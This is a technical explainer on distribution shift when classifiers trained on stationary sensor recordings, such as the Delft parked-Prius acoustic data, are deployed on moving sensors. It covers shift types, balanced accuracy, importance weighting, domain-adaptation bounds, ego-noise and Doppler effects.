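# Distribution shift when a classifier trained on stationary sensor data is deployed on a moving sensor

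## Fixed and moving sensors, and the terms needed to compare them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Engineers often train a classifier on data from a stationary sensor, such as a camera or microphone, and then use it with a sensor on a car, robot or drone. The sensor's movement can cause distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. The classifier's accuracy may then fall, sometimes to the level of random guessing.

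A group at Delft University of Technology tested this directly with microphones on the roof of a Toyota Prius. They parked the car seven to ten metres short of a junction where buildings hid the crossing street. A car in that street can be heard before it can be seen, because its sound reflects off the walls. In *Hearing What You Cannot See*, Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise hidden cars from those reflections. In *Acoustic Perception in Intelligent Vehicles Using a Single Microphone System*, Mattar (2020) found that a neural network that did well on recordings from the parked Prius did no better than chance on recordings made while it was moving. The recordings are called Occluded Vehicle Acoustic Detection (OVAD).

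### Why the parked recordings come first

Stationary data are recordings from a sensor that stays still, and moving data are recordings from one that travels. Objects in the scene may move in both.

Safety is the most obvious reason to begin with stationary data. Recording a dangerous encounter from a moving car requires two cars to reach a blind corner at the same moment. The Delft group allowed only its own members to drive the second car, and an observer at the junction signalled to both drivers when to set off. Recording from the parked Prius put nobody at risk, and passing drivers could take part without knowing it. Cost is another reason. Mattar notes that stationary recording could be done without the research car, using only a microphone with storage and a processor, and that several such kits could record in parallel.

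Labels are also easier to get with a stationary sensor. For the parked car, the group marked the last video frame before the other car came into view. This method fails once the Prius rolls forward onto the junction, because the other car can then be in direct line of sight but outside the frame of the forward-facing camera. The group had to mark the moment when the Prius passed its old parking position instead.

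Schulz and colleagues mention another advantage of stationary data, which is that the approaching car's position is the main thing that varies. This gives good control in a first experiment, but it also means that a classifier later deployed on a moving car has been trained without much of the variation found on the road.

### Kinds of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes a classification problem by its inputs x, its label y and a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of the two. In the Delft case, x is one second of sound and y is "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The training distribution is the P(x, y) from which the training examples are drawn, here the clips from the parked Prius. The test distribution is the P(x, y) from which the examples used for scoring are drawn, here the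 clips from the driving Prius. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions.

A joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. The common types of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(x, y) stays fixed.

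In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Rain noise might be rare in the parked clips and common in the driving clips, while a vehicle is just as likely to be present in both when a particular sound is heard.

A change in P(y | x), the distribution of labels given the input, is often called concept shift. A low rumble in the parked clips nearly always came from an approaching car, but when the Prius is moving, the same sound may come from its own tyres.

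In label shift, the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. For example, vehicles are heard in half the clips from a microphone beside a main road and in one in twenty from an identical microphone in a quiet lane, but they sound alike in both places.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift. They themselves reserve the term for problems in which the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Under their rule, a microphone classifier for vehicles could not undergo covariate shift, because the vehicle causes the noise. Several of the definitions they collected require only that P(y | x) stay the same, which is more practical for sensors. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that this condition can hold even where the label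 causes the input, provided that the input identifies the label with certainty, which the faint sound of an engine behind a corner does not.

Coverage is the set of conditions that occur in the training data with non-zero probability. Mathematicians call this set the support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. If every training clip comes from a car at rest, the noise of its own tyres at 30 km/h lies outside coverage. The types of shift above are hard to apply to such inputs, because the training distribution does not determine P(y | x) for inputs that never occur in it, and so there is no definite answer to whether P(y | x) has changed.

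A car that pulls away probably causes several of these changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought shifts in which both P(x) and P(y | x) change were rare, and considered them impossible to solve. More recent work treats the mixture as normal. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in performance into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the outcome given the input. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the input part further, which suits the parked car better. The driving clips may contain more of the faint, distant vehicles that were already difficult in the parked clips, or familiar sounds that now go with a different label, or sounds that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting the parked clips can help with the faint vehicles, but absent sounds call for new recordings.

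### Three meanings of movement

A data set "with movement" can be any of three things, and a classifier that copes with one need not cope with the others.

A stationary sensor can record moving objects. *Acoustic recognition of motorized vehicles with a moving listener* (Van Laar, 2019) used RoadCube, a set of roadside recordings for which students had placed eight microphones on a cube-shaped frame a quarter of a metre from the road. The vehicles move but the frame does not, so a set like this has no examples of ego-motion, the movement of the sensor's own platform, however many vehicles it contains.

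Somebody may also move a sensor once and leave it in a new place, and wildlife cameras are the standard example. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes photographs from fixed camera traps and uses different cameras for training and testing. A standard image classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the classes) of 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from the other cameras. All the cameras were fixed, so a change of place can substantially lower a classifier's score without any ego-motion.

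The remaining case is a sensor that moves while it records. The viewpoint then changes within a single clip, and the platform adds its own noise, called ego-noise. Driving also takes the sensor to new places, so this case is easy to confuse with relocation. A test that goes from a car parked in one street to a car driving through another changes both motion and location, so the cause of a poor score is unclear. OVAD is valuable mainly because it includes recordings from the parked and the driving car at the same five junctions. This controls for location only partly, because the driving car passes through positions that the parked car never occupied.

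### Confusion matrices and balanced accuracy

A confusion matrix is a table of counts that sets the true labels against the classifier's outputs. With two classes it has four cells: vehicles recognised, vehicles missed, false alarms, and empty clips correctly labelled as empty. Plain accuracy is the share of all clips that land in the two correct cells. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that the classifier recognises:

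balanced accuracy = ½ × (vehicles recognised ÷ all vehicle clips + empty clips recognised ÷ all empty clips)

Suppose 10 of the 100 clips in a test set contain a vehicle. One model has learned nothing and always outputs "no vehicle". A second model has learned to detect vehicles but makes some mistakes.

| Model | Vehicles recognised | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Empty clips recognised | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
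|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no vehicle" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Imperfect detector | 7 | 3 | 18 | 72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The useless model has the highest plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Any model that ignores its input scores 0.5 on average, which is why 0.5 counts as chance for two classes. If a model outputs "vehicle" at random with probability q, it correctly labels on average a share q of the vehicles and a share 1 − q of the empty clips, and the mean of these two shares is 0.5 for any q.

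Mattar chose balanced accuracy over the F1 score, which is more common in sound detection, because F1 doesn't count correctly recognised empty clips. With eight vehicle clips and three empty ones, a model that always outputs "vehicle" gets an F1 of 0.84 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The single number doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes, so only the confusion matrix can distinguish a detector that always outputs "vehicle" from one that always outputs "no vehicle". Both score 0.5, though on the road the first would give a warning at every corner and the second would never give one.

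### Why a transfer test needs a baseline

In a transfer test, researchers train a model on stationary data only and score it on moving data. Comparing this score with the same model's score on held-out stationary data is the wrong way to measure the shift, because moving data may be harder to classify regardless of training. For example, if wind and tyre noise drown out an approaching car, no classifier will recognise it.

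*WILDS* makes this argument with photographs of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat heads are harder to tell apart, so a model that does worse in a new region might have done just as badly if it had been trained on pictures from that region. The solution is to hold the test data fixed and change only the training data. For a moving sensor, this requires a moving-data baseline, which is the score of the same kind of model when it is both trained and tested on moving data.

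Let A be the score for training and testing on stationary data, B the transfer test and C the moving-data baseline. Then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The first bracket is roughly the loss caused by the extra difficulty of the moving condition, and the second is the loss caused by the shift. If A = 0.90, B = 0.65 and C = 0.67, nearly all of the loss comes from the extra difficulty, and the engineers should check the microphone and its position on the car. If C is 0.88 instead, the moving recordings contain enough information, but the model lacked the right training.

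A fair baseline needs as much moving data as there was stationary data, but researchers lack moving data. A smaller training set lowers C and makes the shift look milder than it is. None of the data sets in *WILDS* had enough data from the new condition for the full comparison. *WILDS* often trained instead on a mixture of old and new data, about the size of the original training set, and tested on the new data alone. It acknowledged that this may also set the baseline a little low, because the model has to fit both conditions. Where many sites were divided at random between training and testing, as with the camera traps, it expected both groups of sites to be equally difficult and used the ordinary score on the old condition as the baseline.

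Van Laar provides a real example with a baseline. He recorded one-second clips from a parked and a driving Prius, then trained four types of classifier on each set and on the roadside RoadCube clips. The following balanced accuracies, calculated from his confusion matrices, are ranges across the four types.

| Training data | Tested on parked-car clips | Tested on driving-car clips |
|---|---|---|
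| Roadside microphones | 0.58–0.70 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Parked car | 0.56–0.64 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Driving car | not tested | 0.63–0.74 |

The parked-car classifiers labelled almost every driving clip "no vehicle". Three of the four missed all 24 vehicles, and the fourth recognised three. Their plain accuracy was still 0.71 to 0.75 because 77 of the 101 test clips contained no vehicle. A model that always output "no vehicle" would have reached 0.76.

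The bottom row shows that the driving clips were not too hard to classify. Classifiers trained with driving data did clearly better than chance on the same 101 clips, although they had fewer training clips than the parked-car classifiers. The roadside row supports the distinction between moving objects and a moving sensor, because those classifiers still worked on a different stationary sensor but did no better than chance on a moving one.

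The share of the gap due to motion is less certain. Van Laar parked at five spots and drove on three other stretches of road, and the driving-car classifiers had the advantage of training on clips from the same drives as their test clips. The difference between 0.47–0.52 and 0.63–0.74 therefore includes the effect of a change of place, and it is based on 24 vehicles.

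## What theory says about conditions missing from the training data

Van Laar's classifiers were trained only on clips from parked cars. When training data have the wrong mix of conditions, the standard statistical correction is to give some examples more weight than others. This works if every condition of use appears at least occasionally in the training data. Purely stationary data do not meet that requirement, so any success in motion must depend on a further assumption about how the parked clips relate to the driving ones.

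### Weighting the training examples

Let p_train(x) and p_use(x) be the probabilities of an input x in training and in use, and let e(x) be the probability that the classifier gets x wrong. Under covariate shift P(y | x) is the same in both conditions, and so e(x) is too. Then

error in use = Σ p_use(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) ÷ p_train(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand sum is an average over the training distribution in which each error counts w(x) = p_use(x) ÷ p_train(x) times. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this correction, now called importance weighting, in 2000. If 5% of the parked clips and 20% of the driving clips contain rain, each rainy parked clip gets a weight of 4 and each dry one a weight of 0.84. An engineer can use the weights to estimate the error in use, or to train a classifier with errors on rainy clips counted more heavily.

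Calculating the weights requires driving clips but no labels for them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends training a second classifier to tell parked clips from driving clips. If there are equal numbers of both and this classifier gives a parked clip an 80% probability of coming from the driving set, that clip gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves that the weighted estimate is correct on average, but its reliability depends on the mean of the squared weights. Dividing the number of examples by this mean gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted examples that would be as informative.

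Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training clips come from a moving car and the other 980 from a parked one. Suppose also that the classifier will be used only on moving cars, and that the 20 clips are otherwise typical of use. Reweighting the training data to match use gives each moving clip a weight of 100% ÷ 2% = 50 and each parked clip a weight of 0. The mean squared weight is 0.02 × 50² = 50, so the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20, the same as if the parked clips had been discarded. If the classifier's true error is 10%, an estimate from 20 independent clips has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 clips. Twenty clips from a single drive would give an even less precise estimate, because they share a road and a day's weather.

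Training data can contain too few examples of a condition even when no condition has zero probability. Cortes and colleagues drew training and test points from Gaussian clusters, which have nonzero density everywhere. When the training clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the test clusters, the weighted classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the width, it learned successfully. For Gaussian clusters like these, the mean squared weight is finite only if the ratio of training width to test width exceeds about 0.71. Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that using fewer input features can raise the effective sample size, and they recommend reducing the features before any reweighting.

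Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights clearly affected neural networks early in training, but the effect then faded. For most of the weight ratios they tried, from 256:1 to 1:256, the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. A 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, came to a similar conclusion. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect fades when a network can separate its training classes completely. Roughly, weights determine which examples a model favors when it can't fit them all, so they stop mattering once a network fits every example.

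### Conditions with no training examples

Where p_train(x) is zero, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero. The textbook recommends thinking of it as infinite, but there is no training example to apply it to. The weighted sum runs only over inputs that occur in training, so it leaves out the errors on all other inputs.

Suppose that 90% of use lies outside coverage and that the classifier's error inside coverage is 5%. Write e_out for its error outside:

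error in use = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × e_out

The training data doesn't limit e_out, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total error is between 0.5% and 90.5%. More parked clips would make the 5% more precise but leave the range almost as wide. If all use is outside coverage, the range is 0 to 100%. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove a general version of the upper limit. Their limit is the weighted error where training examples are common enough, plus a penalty for the share of use where they are too rare.

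Classifiers sometimes succeed outside the training data's coverage, so the range is not a forecast. Johansson and colleagues give the example of MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits laid over colour photographs. The original set, MNIST, contains only plain digits, yet networks trained only on MNIST have labelled more than 55% of the MNIST-M images correctly. Guessing would give about 10%, and networks trained on labelled MNIST-M images exceed 95%.

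In recent engineering tests, prediction methods did much worse under conditions absent from the training data than under rare ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven data sets. The methods predicted numbers, such as the strength of concrete, and gave each prediction an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On five data sets, the hardest test used conditions that had no overlap with the training data (such as ship speeds above the training range). On the other two, it introduced a new engine fault or a new season. Eleven methods always gave an interval, and on the hardest tests these intervals contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The twelfth used importance weights and could abstain. It abstained 98% of the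 time on the five data sets without overlap, and replacing estimated weights with exact ones did not make it abstain less often.

Lawal and colleagues also tuned each method on data from the training conditions. The gains carried over to tests that overlapped with training, but on the hardest tests they were almost unrelated to improvement (a rank correlation of 0.04). Predicting numbers from tables is a different task from recognising sounds, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the network that does best on held-out clips recorded while parked will also do best in motion.

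### Motion can change the rule itself

Everything so far assumed covariate shift, but a moving sensor can break that assumption. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a clip is loud or quiet, and a quarter of the clips contain a vehicle whether the sensor is stationary or moving. The counts below are invented.

| | Parked, loud | Parked, quiet | Driving, loud | Driving, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
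| 250 vehicle clips | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| 750 empty clips | 75 | 675 | 720 | 30 |

When the car is parked, 73% of loud clips contain a vehicle. When it is driving, tyre noise makes nearly every clip loud, and only 26% of loud clips contain a vehicle, hardly more than the 25% of all clips that do. The rule "loud means vehicle" is wrong for 12.5% of clips when the car is parked and 72% when it is driving.

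Importance weighting does not help here. Loud clips are about 3.5 times as common in the driving car as in the parked one, so the method gives more weight to loud clips from the parked car, but most of those clips contain vehicles. The weighted estimate of the rule's error rate while driving is 27%, far below the true 72%.

Reweighting can also increase error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two problems with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled deployment data. Reweighting cuts the deployment error from 100% to almost zero in the first problem, where covariate shift holds, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second, where the labels in deployment have changed. An engineer without labels from deployment could not tell which problem they had.

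### Adding speed as an input

If the classifier receives the car's speed v as well as the sound, a single rule can serve both conditions. The rule outputs "vehicle" if the clip is loud and the car is standing still, and "no vehicle" otherwise. In the example, its error is 12.5% when the car is parked and 25% when it is driving. P(y | x, v) no longer has to differ between training and use, because speed now separates the loud clips that suggest a vehicle from those that don't.

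Adding speed v as an input replaces the problem of a changed labelling rule with the problem of a condition missing from the training data. Every parked clip has v = 0, so the training data contain no driving inputs. The importance weights for those inputs are therefore undefined, and the error in use can still be anything from 0 to 100%.

A neural network's first layer multiplies the speed by adjustable coefficients, and training changes each coefficient in proportion to the input it multiplies. Because the speed is zero in every training clip, these coefficients keep their random starting values. At 30 km/h, the network multiplies these random values by 30 and adds the results to its calculation. If the coefficients happen to be zero, speed has no effect and the network applies the rule it learned from parked clips.

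Another fair objection is that the restored assumption rules out almost nothing. The parked clips don't determine the labeling rule at v > 0, so no labels in the driving clips could contradict them. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* similarly points out that when inputs are detailed, the space of possible inputs is so large that two samples will rarely share one, and almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift.

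A full sound recording is a detailed input of this kind. The noise of the car's own tyres may reveal that the car is moving, even without a speedometer. If so, parked and driving clips are never quite alike. Movement can therefore appear as a changed rule or as missing coverage, depending on how much of the sound the classifier receives.

Speed may not be enough even for a classifier trained on moving clips. Let u stand for something nobody measured, such as the road surface. Then

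P(y | x, v) = Σ P(y | x, v, u) × P(u | x, v)

The sum runs over all values of u. If the mix of surfaces changes, the left-hand side changes too, even though the rule for each surface stays the same. Suppose again that a quarter of the clips contain a vehicle. At 30 km/h on asphalt, 90% of vehicle clips and 10% of empty clips are loud, while on cobbles every clip is loud. If 90% of the training clips come from asphalt and the rest from cobbles, 61% of loud clips at 30 km/h contain a vehicle. If 90% of the clips after deployment come from cobbles and the rest from asphalt, 27% of loud clips at that speed contain a vehicle.

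Measuring the surface would fix this, but each new input divides the training data more finely. Ten speeds, five surfaces and four wind conditions make 200 combinations, and each needs training examples unless the model can generalize from the others.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on the error of a classifier in a new condition. It doesn't assume covariate shift. Leaving aside a term for the finite size of the samples, every classifier h in a chosen class H satisfies

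error in use ≤ training error + ½ d + λ

The training error is the error of h on the parked clips. The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between the two conditions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the parked clips and some fraction of the driving clips, and ½ d is the largest difference between these two fractions over all such pairs. An engineer can estimate d without labels, again by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The best joint error λ is the smallest sum of parked error and driving error that a single classifier in H can reach.

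To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on parked and driving clips. The driving error of h is at most the driving error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on driving clips. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on parked clips, which is at most the sum of their parked errors. The driving error of h is therefore at most its parked error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the parked and driving errors of h*.

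For the loud-or-quiet classifier, all three terms follow from the table. The training error of "loud means vehicle" is 0.125. The share of loud clips rises from 27.5% to 97%, so ½ d is 0.695. The best single rule for both conditions is "always no vehicle", which is wrong on 25% of clips in each, so λ is 0.5. The sum is 1.32, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. Bounds this loose are common with moving sensors, because ½ d alone is 1 if a classifier in the relevant class can separate parked from driving clips perfectly. A high bound doesn't prove that a classifier will fail, as the digits example shows.

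A small divergence doesn't prove that the classifier will succeed, because λ may be large, and measuring λ requires labelled driving clips. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the training inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the points halfway between them, all labelled 1. H contains the rules that split the line at a threshold. As the points move closer together, the divergence shrinks towards zero. Covariate shift holds throughout, since no point occurs in both sets, but the threshold that best fits the training data is wrong on nearly every deployment input.

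A better algorithm cannot make up for conditions missing from the training data. Suppose the sensor in use meets only such conditions, and every point it records has label 1. If every point had label 0 instead, the training data and the unlabelled points would look the same. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it does no better than chance. For a car, a certain rumble at 30 km/h could be another vehicle in one case and the car's own axle in the other. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under covariate shift, guarantees require strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large samples.

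The two kinds of shift also differ in field data. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting the exchange of gases and energy between ecosystems and the air. It measures input shift by how well a classifier separates training from test inputs, and conditional shift by the increase in error after correcting for the inputs. The two measures ranked its test scenarios differently. For evaporation from land and plants, the increase in error was large for new times or temperatures and smaller for new places.

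When a few labelled driving clips are available, a classifier can be trained to minimise a weighted average of its errors on driving and parked clips, an approach analysed by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. Their formula for the best weights favours the parked clips more when the divergence between the two kinds of data is small and driving clips are scarce. Unlike strict importance weighting, this approach can still use the 980 parked clips from the earlier example.

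### Matching features across the two conditions

The bound inspired a popular method called feature matching. An engineer trains a network to turn each clip into features that give a low error on the labelled parked clips and have the same distribution for parked and driving clips. If this succeeds, the training error and the divergence between features are both small, and the driving clips no longer appear to lie outside coverage. However, the matching itself can increase the best joint error.

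*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct for both sets. Suppose the two sets are then matched by adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input. Both now fill the interval from 0 to 1 exactly, but the upper half has label 1 in training and the lower half has label 1 in deployment. Any classifier that is right about a point in one condition is now wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Subtracting each condition's average loudness from its clips is a matching step of this kind and might cause the same problem.

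Matching can also select the wrong feature. Johansson and colleagues consider two features, A and B, where the label depends only on the sign of B. A and B always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in use. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both conditions and predicts the training labels perfectly. Training error and match quality therefore can't distinguish a classifier that uses A from one that uses B, even though in use the first gets every label wrong and the second makes no errors.

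Matching features across conditions causes errors when label frequencies differ, even if the features are sensible. Suppose half the parked clips contain a vehicle but only 5% of the driving clips do. With perfectly matched features, a classifier outputs "vehicle" equally often in both conditions, so its error rates in the two conditions must add up to at least 45%. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser general lower limit, about 10% in this case, that also covers imperfect matches. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls feature-matching algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

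The experiments behind this criticism used pictures of digits. Zhao and colleagues matched features between three digit collections with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten training steps and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old one kept improving. Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the new collection altogether, and the more they removed, the worse feature matching did. When the new images were also plain MNIST digits, the training data already covered them, so ordinary training would have been a good choice.

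Feature matching can still be useful. With access to unlabelled MNIST-M images, adaptation methods have raised accuracy from just over 55% to more than 80%. But that success depended on the shape of a digit staying the same on any background. Anyone applying feature matching to a car at a junction has to show that a comparable property exists.

### When extrapolation can still work

A classifier can be correct on inputs unlike any in its training data if something other than the training examples links the new inputs to the old ones. The simplest link is a known invariance, meaning that a particular change to the input does not change the label. For example, a cyclist is still a cyclist when the image shifts ten pixels to the left. A network with this invariance built in can recognise cyclists in positions that never occurred in training, and a moving camera produces many such positions.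 The invariance does not help with motion blur, because blur is a different change to the image.

Some features may be unaffected by motion, such as a frequency band without tyre noise. Their distribution within each class is then the same whether the car is parked or driving. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves that a classifier built on such features can be used to check other classifiers, provided that the label frequencies stay the same. For example, if this reference classifier has an error of 4% on parked clips, and a second network disagrees with it on 6% of parked clips and 40% of driving clips, then the second network's error has risen by 34 percentage points, give or take 8. The calculation needs no labels from the driving car, but it assumes that the features are invariant, which has to be established from physics or from labelled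 moving data.

Another option is to use a correct physical model. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, shows that under covariate shift, if a model has the right form, its true parameters give the best predictions at every input. The best parameters then don't depend on the mix of inputs, so reweighting is unnecessary. But the training data must still determine the parameters. Suppose the loudness at the microphone equals the sound of the scene plus k times the car's speed. At a standstill the second term is zero for any k, so k can't be estimated from clips recorded while parked, however many there are. An engineer who knows the formula can find k by driving along an empty road.

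Without such knowledge, we can only assume that similar inputs have similar labels. Chen and Xia's 2026 theory formalizes this assumption in a way that still works when the two conditions do not overlap. It pairs driving inputs with parked inputs, keeping the distances between them small. The resulting bound adds two penalties to the training error, one for those distances and one for the difference in labels within the pairs. The distance penalty grows with how sharply the classifier's output can change as its input changes. Estimating the label penalty again requires labelled clips from both conditions, so it is easier to use the bound to explain a failure in motion than to predict one.

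*Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026), a paper on estimating treatment effects, uses distance more cautiously, shifting the training population only part of the way towards the target population. This leaves the correction incomplete but reduces extrapolation. In a car, the equivalent would be to trust a parked-car classifier at walking pace before trusting it at 30 km/h, which is safe only if the sound changes gradually as the car speeds up.

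## How motion changes what a sensor records

The physics of the sensor determines whether its recordings change gradually as the car carrying it speeds up. An engineer who knows the car's speed and direction can reverse some changes by calculating what a stationary sensor would have recorded. Other changes destroy information, because scenes that look different to a stationary sensor produce identical recordings on a moving one.

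Let s be the scene, m the motion of the sensor and r = g(s, m) the recording. For a known m, s can be recovered from r if no two scenes give the same r. A classifier only needs scenes with different labels to give different recordings.

The moving-data baseline stays high if the change caused by motion is reversible, and falls if motion destroys information. More training can't recover lost information, but a slower car or another sensor might help.

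### Noise from the vehicle

When several independent sounds reach a microphone, their powers add up, not their decibels:

total level = 10 × log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + …)

Suppose the street has a background level of 50 dB, a target vehicle contributes 55 dB, and the car carrying the sensor makes 65 dB of noise when it drives.

| | Target absent | Target present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
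| Parked | 50.0 dB | 56.2 dB | 6.2 dB |
| Driving | 65.1 dB | 65.5 dB | 0.4 dB |

A classifier that uses only loudness would learn a threshold of about 53 dB from the parked clips. The driving clips are louder than this with or without a target, so it would output "target" for all of them. A classifier trained on the driving clips would learn a threshold of about 65.3 dB and output "no target" for every parked clip. Each classifier would make no errors in the condition it was trained on and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 in the other.

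Van Laar's classifiers, trained on clips from a parked car, labelled almost every driving clip "no vehicle", which is the opposite of the error in this example. Total loudness was therefore probably not their main cue.

If the ego-noise were always exactly 65 dB, the change would be reversible, because an engineer could subtract its power from the total. Real ego-noise fluctuates. *An embedded multichannel sound acquisition system for drone audition* (2021) gives a standard deviation of 0.42 dB for the noise of a flying drone over 50 seconds, about as much as the target adds in the driving example. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their readings follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, and their averages are Δ apart. The best possible threshold then has an error rate of

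Φ(−Δ ÷ 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.42 dB, the error is practically zero for the parked clips and 32% for the driving clips. No amount of training lowers the 32% as long as a single loudness reading is the only input. Averaging ten independent readings would reduce it to about 7%, but a driver at a blind corner may not have time for ten.

Measured levels inside cars are similar to those in the example. In *CAVEMOVE*, Stefanakis, Kalaitzakis and colleagues (2025) recorded noise in four cars and compared it with normal speech from the driver's seat. The following ranges are for closed windows. dBA is a decibel scale weighted for human hearing, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the speech level minus the noise level.

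| Condition | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still, ventilation off | 43–49 dBA | 16 to 22 dB |
| Standing still, ventilation at second setting | 61–72 dBA | −9 to 4 dB |
| 40 km/h, ventilation off | 60–66 dBA | 1.5 to 4 dB |
| 90 km/h, ventilation off | 66–71 dBA | −4 to −1 dB |

A parked car with its ventilation on can be as loud inside as a car at 40 km/h. Stationary data can therefore include noise as loud as that of driving, although fan noise sounds different from tyre noise.

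The Delft recordings have a similar overlap. Schulz and colleagues report that the car, a hybrid Prius, had its combustion engine running in about 70% of the driving recordings and 19.5% of the parked ones. Importance weighting could correct for this difference by giving parked clips with engine noise about 3.6 times their original weight, but it can't add tyre noise, which the parked clips lack.

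Noise doesn't always rise with speed. *The trajectoRIR Database* (2025) contains recordings from microphones on a motorised cart that travelled at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s. The cart was quietest at 0.4 m/s, so a test at the lowest speed would not have been the easiest. Most of the noise energy was below 250 Hz. A filter could remove that band, but a classifier that uses those frequencies, such as the Delft group's, which used sound from 50 to 1,500 Hz, would lose any cues in them.

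Drones are a more extreme case. For *DroneAudioset*, Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) bolted drones to a frame, ran the propellers and played human sounds through a loudspeaker. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from −2.5 dB to −57.2 dB, so the drone noise had between about 1.8 and 500,000 times the power of the signal. Noise-suppression methods performed poorly below −30 dB, the level at which the noise has a thousand times the signal's power. Microphones below the drone, in the wind from its propellers, gave the worst results. A better method or microphone position might still recover some of the information, so these results don't prove that it is gone.

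The drones in that experiment never left the frame, so the recordings capture ego-noise but not the effects of travel. In the 2021 drone recordings, the noise was about equally loud whether the drone hovered or moved, but its pitch was stable only while the drone hovered. Propeller noise consists of a base frequency and its multiples. If the base is 200 Hz, the tenth multiple is at 2,000 Hz and the eleventh at 2,200 Hz. When the propellers turn 5% faster, the tenth moves to 2,100 Hz, halfway between the old positions. A filter tuned to a hovering drone would then remove the wrong frequencies in that range.

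Very loud noise can also exceed the microphone's range, which cuts off the peaks of the waveform and gives different peaks the same value. Subtracting the noise afterwards does not restore them. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car whose outside microphones were chosen with an overload point of at least 130 dB to make them robust to wind noise.

### Doppler shift

A radar transmits radio waves and compares the frequency of the echo with that of the original signal. When the radar and an object approach each other, the echo comes back at a higher frequency. The difference is called the Doppler shift:

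Doppler shift = 2v cos θ ÷ λ

Here v is the speed of the radar relative to the object, θ is the angle between this motion and the line to the object, and λ is the wavelength. Many car radars work at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.9 mm. A speed of 15 km/h is 4.2 m/s.

| Radar | Object | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | Wall | 0 |
| Parked | Pedestrian walking towards the radar at 1.4 m/s | 0.7 kHz |
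| Driving at 15 km/h | Wall straight ahead | 2.1 kHz |
| Driving at 15 km/h | Wall at 60° to the direction of travel | 1.1 kHz |
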